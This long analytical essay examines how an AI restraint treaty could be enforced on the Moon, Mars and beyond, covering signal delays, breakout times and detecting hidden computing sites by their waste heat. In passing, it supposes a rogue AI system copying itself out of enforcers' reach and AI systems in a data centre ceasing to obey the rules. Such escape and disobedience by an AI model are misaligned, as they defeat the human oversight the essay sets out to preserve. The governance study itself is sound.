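# Enforcing AI restraint within the solar system and between the stars

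## What is to be enforced, and the distances involved

An AI restraint regime is an agreement, with means of enforcement, that forbids or limits the development of AI judged too dangerous. No such regime exists. People who propose one mostly have a single planet in mind, where an inspector can reach almost any building within a day or two and a signal crosses the globe in a fraction of a second. But space agencies and companies plan to keep people and machines on the Moon and later on Mars, and a few writers consider settlements around other stars. If a regime were created and people settled these places, inspectors would have to enforce it in places they need months or years to reach, and beyond some distance enforcement would fail. That distance depends partly on physics, which can be calculated, and partly on politics, for which there are only analogies.

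### What the rule would forbid

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless governments step in, has written a full draft of such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It does this mainly by limiting training, the long computation that produces an AI model. Engineers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The draft forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which was near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24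 FLOP, four times the limit.

The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Nvidia sells them in servers of eight that weigh about 130 kg each, so 16 weigh roughly a quarter of a tonne, before power supply and cooling. A modest lander could carry enough hardware to exceed the limit.

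Limits on chips alone would not last. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, so that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They therefore also want to forbid some research, including work on much more efficient training and on training spread across many sites, which would be hard to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking that nobody does forbidden research, which is harder than counting chips.

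Politicians have begun to propose parts of this restraint. A US bill of September 2026 would ban superintelligence permanently and set up a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills with the same aim in the United States and Britain. World leaders at the United Nations also called for restraint in the superintelligence race in September 2026. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but wanted practical solutions to follow.

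The case for applying the rule everywhere rests on the premise that whoever builds the wrong system endangers everyone, not only themselves. If only the cautious stopped, that danger would remain because others would carry on. Scher and colleagues guess that a pause by the United States alone might gain six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. The premise is contested. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, while the majority put it lower.

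Scher and colleagues speak of an actor building ASI "anywhere on earth", but their argument applies to any place from which the danger could spread. A hostile superintelligence on Mars could send software and instructions to Earth in at most 22 minutes and could later build spacecraft, so on MIRI's premises a Martian settlement needs the same rule as a data centre in Nevada. Anyone who thinks such a system could do harm only with factories and weapons nearby has less reason to police Mars.

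The rule's duration matters just as much, because a short pause would be over before anyone lived off Earth. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt could last decades. They would lift it once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), there was consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse were in place. They concede that even five years might reduce the risk substantially. Some AI companies hope to hand alignment research to AI systems, which could shorten the wait further, but Scher and colleagues call that an irresponsible gamble. NASA's planners have studied crewed missions to Mars as early as the 2030s. A five-year halt could end before the first landing, whereas a halt of several decades, or the permanent ban in the American bill, would probably have to cover at least a few people and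 many computers beyond Earth.

### Inspection, interdiction and deterrence

Inspection means checking a site's computers and their use, by people, robots or instruments on the spot. The nearest model on Earth is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs cameras and sensors around the clock at nuclear facilities. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft agreement names this as a precedent for watching AI chips. Another precedent is the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets one state demand to inspect another's site at short notice. The draft relies heavily on physical presence because today's remote methods are easy to defeat. An owner whose chips nobody has located can decline to install the monitoring software. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve each monitored training run.

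Interdiction means physically or electronically stopping a project that is under way. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating. Iraq then pursued a bomb in secret by other means, which shows the limits of interdiction. MIRI's draft allows narrow cyber or military operations against a facility developing ASI, but only in an emergency or after other measures have failed. The attacking state must explain itself publicly and stop when the project stops.

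Deterrence means preventing a violation by credibly threatening a response that would leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each refrained from a nuclear attack because the other could still have struck back. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a version for AI called Threat of Sabotage, in which states hold back because they expect rivals to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. They doubt that it would be stable. It works only while states can monitor and reach one another's projects. They can do both today largely because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips in places that are hard to hide. Distance makes both harder, even if training still needs as many chips.

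Inspection and interdiction prevent a violation or cut it short, while punishment comes afterwards and cannot undo it. When North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions within a week, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons. The world has lived with that failure because other states can contain a state with a few warheads. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, nobody would be able to impose sanctions after a violation.

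Deterrence combines prevention and punishment, since it uses the threat of punishment to prevent an offence. That is enough for most crimes, but a developer who expects to succeed in building dangerous AI also expects to be beyond punishment, so a threat to retaliate afterwards does little to deter them. A threat to stop the project before it finishes can still work, which means deterrence depends on the ability to interdict. Threats of retaliation would carry more weight if it turns out that states can contain dangerous AI after it is built, as they have contained North Korea. Across light-years, even ordinary punishment is harder to use as a deterrent, because it arrives years after the offence.

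### Distances, delays and travel times

Enforcement signals, such as a query, a sensor reading or an order to shut down, travel at the speed of light, and their one-way travel time is called the light delay. Inspectors, robots and weapons travel at the speed of spacecraft. The table gives the light delay and the spacecraft travel time for the places that matter, with travel times based on past missions where there are any. Beyond the Moon, distances are easier to handle in astronomical units (AU). One AU is the distance from Earth to the Sun, about 150 million km or 8.3 light-minutes.

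| Place | Distance from Earth | One-way light delay | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low orbit (height of the International Space Station) | about 400 km | about a thousandth of a second | 3 hours to about a day |
| Moon | about 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | about 3 days (Apollo) |
| Mars | 55 to 401 million km | 3 to 22 minutes | usually 6 to 9 months, at most about 12 |
| Jupiter | about 590 to 970 million km | 33 to 54 minutes | 13 months to fly past (New Horizons); almost 5 years to enter orbit (Juno) |
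| Neptune | about 4.5 billion km (30 AU) | about 4 hours | 12 years to fly past (Voyager 2) |
| Kuiper belt: Pluto | about 4.8 billion km | about 4.5 hours | 9.5 years to fly past (New Horizons) |
| Kuiper belt: Arrokoth | about 6.4 billion km | about 6 hours | 13 years to fly past (New Horizons) |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | about 40 trillion km (4.24 light-years) | 4.24 years | no mission yet |

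The Mars figures follow NASA's mission planning. *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* (McBrayer, Chai and Judd) gives a transit time of 6 to 12 months, and rarely as little as four. The planets are well placed for these flights about every 26 months, so a ship that misses its window may wait longer for the next one than the flight itself takes.

The "months of travel" often mentioned in discussions of governing space applies only to the inner solar system. New Horizons, NASA's probe to Pluto, left Earth faster than any spacecraft before it and crossed the Moon's orbit in nine hours. According to NASA's *15 Years Ago*, it took nine and a half years to reach Pluto, and would have taken 14 years without a push from Jupiter's gravity.

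An inspector has to stop at the destination, which means carrying fuel to brake or taking a slower route. New Horizons flew past Jupiter 13 months after launch, while Juno, which went into orbit there, took five years. No spacecraft has orbited Neptune, and NASA lists Voyager 2 as the only one to have visited it. The outer-planet travel times in the table are therefore optimistic for on-site inspections of computers.

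As a rule of thumb, a probe takes about two years to travel one light-hour. New Horizons took nine and a half years to cover four and a half light-hours, and Voyager 1 has kept almost the same pace. *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that Voyager 1 passed one light-day from Earth in November 2026, 49 years after launch. At that pace, the trip to Proxima Centauri would take about 76,000 years. Better engines would shorten all of these times, though nobody can say by how much, but the light delays are fixed.

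Under MIRI's draft, a signatory has five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation. A message's round trip takes under 45 minutes to Mars and about eight hours to Neptune, so the deadline could stay almost unchanged across the solar system. The exception comes every 26 months, when the Sun passes between Earth and Mars. McBrayer and colleagues expect this to disrupt contact for two to three weeks. A relay satellite well ahead of Earth or behind it on the same orbit could pass messages around the Sun, adding about five minutes each way. The answer to an inquiry sent to Proxima Centauri would take at least eight and a half years to arrive.

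Clauses that require people to travel fail at much shorter distances than those that require only messages. A short-notice challenge inspection is possible on the Moon if a rocket is ready, but on Mars only if the inspectors already live there. A state that wants to leave the agreement must give twelve months' notice, during which the others make sure that it keeps no capacity to build ASI. That is about long enough for a team to reach Mars if a launch window is open, but even ten years would be too short for Neptune.

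Enforcement machines far from Earth would have to act without waiting for instructions. A signal took nine hours to travel to Pluto and back, so the controllers of New Horizons loaded commands for the whole encounter into its computer beforehand. Ten days before the closest approach, the computer became overloaded and they lost contact, recovering with only hours to spare. Enforcement would probably be harder, because New Horizons was a cooperative spacecraft and nobody on site was trying to deceive it.

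### Who has raised the question

Researchers who study the long-run future come closest to asking directly how AI restraint could be enforced in space. *Space governance*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that if groups rush to settle space independently, it could become far harder to get all of humanity to agree, for instance on banning a powerful weapons technology. It counts 400 to 500 people working directly on space governance, and fewer than five studying it with the very long term in mind. It calls its own long-term case very speculative. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that countries could sign rules for space now that take effect only later, for example once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

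The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale expansion into space would make catastrophe more likely, and that humanity should therefore hold off. For critics like him, the difficulty of enforcing rules at a distance is a reason not to settle space.

Lawyers and scholars of government ask how far authority can extend. *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy*, in The Space Review, argues that law reaches only as far as the messages that carry it and the power that backs it, so jurisdiction weakens with distance. It also suggests that off-world embargoes might work through expired access keys instead of naval patrols. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) extends earlier work on governing Mars to missions between the stars, and *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015) leaves open whether political institutions on that scale are possible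 even in principle.

Astronomers have measured the distances very precisely, and the travel times come from real flights, but nobody knows whether anyone will found a lasting settlement on Mars or whether governments will agree to restrain AI in the first place. For the politics, writers draw on history, usually that of the European empires. The comparison is somewhat encouraging, because Britain governed colonies for centuries when a voyage took months. However, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), an astronomy paper, notes that some colonies stayed in line only because the European powers spent heavily on projecting military force over long distances. Britain also had time to send a fleet, because a colonial revolt usually took years to become a threat to London. A fleet that needs eight months to reach Mars could arrive in time to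 stop an AI project that needs five years, but not one that needs five weeks.

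## How fast a rogue project could become dangerous

A rogue project is an AI development effort, by people or by AI systems, that breaks the regime's rules. Whether enforcers can stop one depends on how long it needs to become dangerous. Specialists in nuclear non-proliferation use a similar measure called breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it dropped all restraint. Before Iran signed a nuclear deal in 2015, its breakout time was two or three months, and the deal's limits stretched that to about a year. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran expanded its enrichment, and in July 2024 US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put its breakout time at one or two weeks.

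For AI, breakout time runs from the start of a violation until the project is too capable for anyone to stop. That end point is harder to define than the nuclear one, where inspectors treat highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb. Nobody knows how much computing would make an AI system unstoppable. A project might reach that point when its system can defend the site, or much sooner, if the system sends a copy of itself somewhere the enforcers cannot reach.

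Nuclear specialists also distinguish breakout, an open rush to build a weapon at known facilities, from "sneak-out", which uses secret ones. A rogue AI project could take either route. The operator of a licensed data centre could switch thousands of running chips to forbidden work. A hidden project would have far fewer chips but might go unnoticed for years.

### The timing condition

Enforcers succeed only if their response time is shorter than the breakout time:

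detection + signal delay + decision + travel < breakout time

Detection is the time until somebody notices the violation. Signal delay is the time the news and any order sent in reply take to cross space. Decision is the time governments take to agree on a response, and travel is the time until inspectors or weapons arrive.

Israel's 2007 strike on a secret Syrian nuclear reactor shows how long each stage of a response can take. American intelligence dated the start of construction at Al Kibar to 2001, Israel obtained photographs of the inside in March 2007, and its aircraft destroyed the reactor that September. Detection therefore took about six years and the decision about six months, while the flight took a few hours and the signal delay was negligible. Israel acted in time only because the reactor was not yet running. On Earth, detection and decision can make up nearly all of the response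 time. For a site on Mars, travel alone would add most of a year.

If the response has to fly from Earth, the signal delay counts once, because only the news has to cross. If Earth sends an order to a device already on the spot, the delay counts twice. Pre-positioned enforcement, meaning inspectors, shut-off devices or weapons placed near a site before any violation, removes the travel time. Suppose the breakout time is five weeks and enforcers need two weeks to detect the violation and decide. That leaves three weeks for the news and the order, so Earth could control a device up to ten and a half light-days away, which is about 1,800 AU, or sixty times as far as Neptune. Without the device, enforcers from Earth could not reach even Mars in time. At Proxima Centauri the round trip for signals takes eight and a half years, so an order from Earth would arrive too late for any shorter breakout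 time, however quickly people detect the violation and decide.

Enforcers will not know the breakout time in advance. Since a late response may be useless, they have to plan for the shortest time they find plausible, which is much shorter than their best guess.

### Chips and stolen models

A project that starts from nothing has to train a model, and the time this takes depends on how many chips the project has. An H100 chip performs about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, and large training runs might achieve half of that, which is the rate used in the table. The larger run in the table is the size of GPT-4's, for which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

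| H100 chips | Time for 10^24 FLOP (the limit in MIRI's draft) | Time for 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | about 40 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 2 to 3 days |

These times assume a single successful run and no loss from linking many chips together. A real project would also need chips for experiments. The times still explain why Scher and colleagues capped unmonitored hardware at 16 chips. A group under the cap needs two years to reach the training limit and could not repeat GPT-4 within a working lifetime.

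Better software weakens that protection. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, after five years 16 chips could train a model as good as GPT-4 in about two months. GPT-4 is weak by the standards of late 2026, but the same arithmetic would apply to stronger models later. The trend depends on thousands of researchers, many of whom publish their results. News of a better algorithm reaches Mars within 22 minutes, whereas a shipment of chips takes months.

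A rogue project could skip training by stealing a trained model. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte. In April 2024 NASA's Psyche probe sent data by laser at 25 megabits a second across 226 million km, about one and a half times the distance from Earth to the Sun. At that rate a terabyte takes less than four days to send, and a passenger could also carry it on a drive. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, just enough to hold such a model. So a settlement that kept within the cap could run one copy of a stolen frontier model, or of a model whose developer had published its weights, which no regime could then recall.

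One copy would give the settlement a very capable assistant. Going beyond the stolen model takes further research, which depends on how good the model already is and how many copies can work at once.

### How quickly the models improve

The best available evidence on the first of these comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. In early 2025 the doubling time was about seven months.

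METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives each AI model six attempts at every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people took. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually finishes several times faster than the person.

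The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. If the trend continued, in about nine months models would reach tasks that take a person a working month, and in just under two years tasks that take a working year. This extrapolation doesn't forecast superintelligence, since nobody has shown what horizon, if any, makes a system dangerous.

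Statisticians have found the growth rate of AI time horizons more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the present pace. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling therefore need not mean steady progress.

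A more serious limit is that METR's tasks, unlike most real research, come with clear instructions and mostly have answers a computer can check. The November update added some open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

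Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google have published for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. If AI performance improved as fast on real work as on benchmarks, breakout would come about a year and a half later than the extrapolated horizons imply. Naam thinks the gap is widening, in which case the delay would be longer and harder to predict.

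### When AI does the research

A rogue project that uses AI to improve AI might speed up as it goes. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper each year, and the stock of chips that run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these let the number of AI workers grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows about 4%. Once AI systems match the total research effort of humans, that growth would carry over directly to research effort. In their conservative case, where training runs have hit their limits, AI research effort still grows fivefold a year.

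A rogue project with a fixed stock of chips keeps only the part of this growth that comes from the software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI software and the better systems improve it again. The loop sustains itself if doubling the research effort at least doubles the software's performance, and each round then comes faster than the last. Otherwise, progress fades after an early burst. MacAskill and Moorhouse judge the odds of a self-sustaining loop to be roughly even, and say that it must eventually hit a ceiling. That ceiling may be far off, since they estimate that language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does.

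The first detailed evidence from inside a company came in November 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their findings. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

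Estimates of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central figure at 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds acceleration, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

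Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling research labour, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from using more chips and partly from better software. If chips contribute 40 units a year and software 60, which roughly fits the growth rates that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, then doubling the total to 200 while chips still contribute 40 requires 160 from software, about 2.7 times as much as before.

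Better software in turn needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the chips for experiments stay the same, software progress grows only with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra settles on about ten times the labour, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

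If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports a slightly slower projection by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A year earlier, Scher and colleagues expected that automated research could produce substantially superhuman AI in "months or a few years". All of these estimates are for large companies that keep buying chips.

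### How far a hidden project would lag

A hidden project works with much less. The most detailed treatment is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly control AI chips under an arrangement called Plan A, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario, which its writer contributed to, in which inspectors trace 98.5% of existing chips through customer records and the electricity use of large data centres. The planners assume the worst case, in which a government has hidden the remaining 1.5% and is using them to build the most dangerous AI it can. They calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, the point where AI improves itself very rapidly.

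In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the rest of the world has about 100 million doing AI research, 200 times as many. Cotra's square-root rule allows a rough check on the decade. With equally good researchers and a two-hundredth of the chips for experiments, the hidden project would need about fourteen years for an advance that took everyone else one. AI researchers need chips too, which would slow it further. But it could copy any method that became public, which Plan A is meant to limit by relying on more chips for progress and holding back new algorithms.

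The estimate of a decade may still be too long. *Additional research for Plan A* says that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they "continue to have substantial uncertainty". The estimate also came four months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which in Cotra's view points to much shorter timelines than the same group had projected earlier.

The main dispute is about algorithms. In the comments on the announcement of *AI 2040*, one critic argued that researchers would probably discover a method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that controlling large data centres would then achieve little. Another commenter replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing. If so, a small project could not find such a method alone, but it could still use one that a large laboratory had published. This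 is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as chips.

A settlement beyond Earth is a long way from having hardware on the scale of Plan A's hidden project. Nvidia's servers weigh about 16 kg per H100 chip, so 500,000 H100s would weigh about 8,000 tonnes, not counting power supply or cooling. That is nearly 20 times the mass of the International Space Station. Newer chips do more computation per kilogram, and a settlement able to make its own chips would not need to ship them.

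### The case for a slower breakout

Sceptics point out that machine-learning researchers often wait days for an experiment to finish, and that a system that thinks ten times faster would wait just as long. Adding researchers also brings diminishing returns, because they duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a hundred times more research effort in a year would speed up progress only about thirtyfold.

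In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will keep improving quickly, but expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on easily verified work and on open-ended work. Choosing what to research next is open-ended, so a project might have thousands of AI programmers and still lack good ideas.

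Past forecasts give another reason for caution. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would match humans by 2010, and by 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. He based both forecasts on how much computing a brain does.

The point about organisations applies less to a rogue project, which need not wait for society to adopt anything, has no customers or regulators to satisfy, and can arrange its work around AI from the first day. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic sped up even though it had to wait for experiments. But Anthropic has far more chips for experiments than a hidden project would have. The case for a slow breakout is therefore much stronger for a small hidden site than for a large data centre that turns to forbidden work. The doubt about open-ended research applies to both, and the evidence does not yet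 settle it.

### Three scenarios: weeks, months and years

The three breakout times below are working assumptions for testing each means of enforcement. None is a forecast.

| Scenario | Breakout time | Starting point | Chips | Research done by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks | 5 weeks | a system close to improving itself unaided | as many as a leading AI company | AI alone |
| Months | 9 months | a leading model of late 2026 | as many as a leading AI company | mostly AI, with people choosing directions |
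| Years | 5 years | published or stolen weights | a small hidden stock, with few additions | people and AI together |

The weeks scenario is an inference, since none of the estimates above is that short. If a leading company needed about a year to go from today's models to superintelligence, as in Cotra's extrapolation, someone who took over its system and chips eleven months in would need only about one more month. This scenario requires the regime to have already let someone come dangerously close to superintelligence.

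The months scenario is Cotra's extrapolation, nearly unchanged, and it fits the lower end of the range that Scher and colleagues give. Off Earth, either of the two faster scenarios would most likely begin with a large licensed data centre whose operators or AI systems stop obeying the rules.

The years scenario covers the hidden project. It is set at five years, half of Plan A's decade, to allow for the uncertainty acknowledged in Plan A and the faster progress METR has since reported. A settlement with only 16 chips would probably need longer, unless someone on Earth published a far more efficient training method.

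## Finding hidden computers by their heat

Enforcers have time to act against a project that needs five years, but only if they find it. A hidden site can keep radio silence and bury its buildings, but its computers must still give off nearly all the power they consume as waste heat. Space is cold, so a warm object should stand out against it, and astronomers have spent more than sixty years thinking about how to find such objects around other stars.

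### Why computers give off heat

Resistance in a chip's circuits turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, because the signals that carry its results take away very little energy. An H100 that draws 700 W therefore warms its surroundings as much as a 700 W electric heater. Counting memory, networking and fans, each H100 in a server needs about 1.3 kW, so a site consuming 100 MW could run about 75,000 of them, roughly a sixth of the hidden stock in the Plan A scenario. The 16 chips that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored use about 20 kW.

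Physics would allow computers to run far cooler than this. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 K, the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. An H100 spends about 3.5 × 10^-13 joules on each low-precision operation, enough for 120 million erasures at Landauer's limit. If one operation needs around a thousand erasures, the chip gives off about 100,000 times more heat than physics demands.

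The limit is lower at lower temperatures. In *Slysh haloes*, an astronomy paper on how to look for alien computers, Garrett (2026) calculates that a machine running close to the limit could do thirty times as many operations per joule at 10 K as at 300 K. Refrigeration cannot provide this gain, because even a perfect refrigerator needs (S − T)/T joules of work for every joule of heat it removes from a computer at temperature T in surroundings at a higher temperature S. Adding that work to the heat gives kS ln 2 per bit, the same as the computer would have released without the refrigerator.

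The saving therefore exists only in naturally cold places. A simple body warmed by the Sun settles at about 278 K divided by the square root of its distance from the Sun in AU, which is 176 K at 2.5 AU and 44 K at 40 AU.

No machine comes near these limits, so chips could still become much more efficient. If they became 100 times as efficient, a site with the same computing capacity would give off 1 MW instead of 100 MW, and a telescope would have to be ten times closer to see it. If efficiency doubled every two years, this improvement would take about thirteen years, well within the decades that a halt might last.

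### Getting rid of heat in a vacuum

On Earth, air and water carry heat away from a data centre. In a vacuum, a site that isn't in contact with the ground can lose heat only by radiating it. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

P = εσAT⁴

Here A is the area, σ is 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and ε is the emissivity, which is 1 for a perfect radiator. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a radiator at half the temperature needs sixteen times the area to radiate the same power. The table gives the size of a flat panel that radiates 100 MW from both faces, and the wavelength at which it glows most strongly.

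| Radiator temperature | Heat from each square metre of surface | Panel area for 100 MW | Peak wavelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 460 W | 0.11 km² | 10 micrometres (mid-infrared) |
| 100 K | 5.7 W | 9 km² | 29 micrometres |
| 50 K | 0.35 W | 140 km² | 58 micrometres (far-infrared) |
| 12 K | 0.0012 W | 42,500 km² | 240 micrometres (submillimetre) |

A 300 K panel radiating 100 MW would cover about fifteen football pitches, and a 12 K panel radiating the same power would be about as large as Denmark. A settlement short of materials would choose the warm panel. Colder panels emit at wavelengths where today's telescopes perform worse.

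### How far away a telescope could see it

Heat that spreads evenly in all directions thins out with the square of the distance. At distance d, each square metre facing the source receives

F = P/(4πd²)

To compare this flux with a telescope's published sensitivity, astronomers work out how much of it falls at the wavelengths the telescope records. They give the result in janskys (1 jansky is 10^-26 watts per square metre per hertz), using microjanskys (millionths of a jansky) for the faintest sources.

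The most sensitive mid-infrared telescope is the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST). According to *Earth Detecting Earth* (2025), a study of how far away present-day human technology would be visible, JWST can detect a point source as faint as 0.5 microjansky at a wavelength of 10 micrometres in a 10,000-second exposure (nearly three hours). Surveys give up sensitivity to cover more sky. In 2010 NASA's WISE satellite scanned the whole sky in about six months. It could detect sources down to 1,000 microjanskys at 12 micrometres and 6,000 at 22, according to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*.

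The next table applies these limits to a 100 MW site with radiators at 300 K, floating alone in space.

| Location of the site | Flux near Earth (W/m²) | Brightness at 10 micrometres | JWST, pointed at the site | WISE, scanning the sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of Mars at its closest | 2.6 × 10^-15 | 6,000 microjanskys | 12,000 times brighter than needed | 8 times brighter than needed |
| Distance of Mars at its farthest | 5 × 10^-17 | 110 microjanskys | 220 times brighter than needed | 7 times too faint |
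| 40 AU | 2.2 × 10^-19 | 0.5 microjansky | just detectable | 1,500 times too faint |
| Proxima Centauri | 5 × 10^-27 | 0.00000001 microjansky | 45 million times too faint | 70 billion times too faint |

The distance at which a telescope can detect a site grows with the square root of the site's power. JWST could detect a 1 GW site out to about 127 AU, but the 16 unmonitored chips, which use 20 kW, only out to about 0.6 AU. WISE would have detected the 100 MW site only within about 1 AU, and a site at 40 AU only if it used about 150 GW.

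The difference between checking one spot and searching the sky matters more than either limit. JWST's mid-infrared camera covers a patch of sky about 1.2 by 1.9 arcminutes, roughly a three-hundredth of the area of the full Moon. At three hours a patch, imaging the whole sky would take about 20,000 years. Imaging only the strip within five degrees of the planets' plane, where most Kuiper belt objects spend their time, would take about 1,800 years. Enforcers with such a telescope could check a suspicious object at 40 AU in a few hours, but they would need a tip to know where to look.

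### Telling a site from a planet or an asteroid

A telescope looking for a site on Mars would also pick up the planet's own heat. Mars absorbs sunlight and gives off about 1.6 × 10^16 W, some 160 million times as much as the site. At Mars's closest approach, JWST's sharpest view at 10 micrometres would blur together a patch of ground about 90 km across, which emits several thousand times as much as the site. Ordinary differences in heat between rock, dust and frost would hide the site completely.

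*Earth Detecting Earth* considers a similar case, the warmth of Hong Kong, which in the most extreme published estimate is 10.5 °C warmer than its surroundings. JWST could detect this warmth from up to about 30 AU if it could see the planet as a disc and the neighbouring ground were uniform. From farther away, where Earth appears as a single point, natural changes in its infrared glow are 50 times larger than the combined effect of all its cities. On the paper's figures, Hong Kong gives off about 65 GW more than the same area of countryside, 650 times the output of the 100 MW site.

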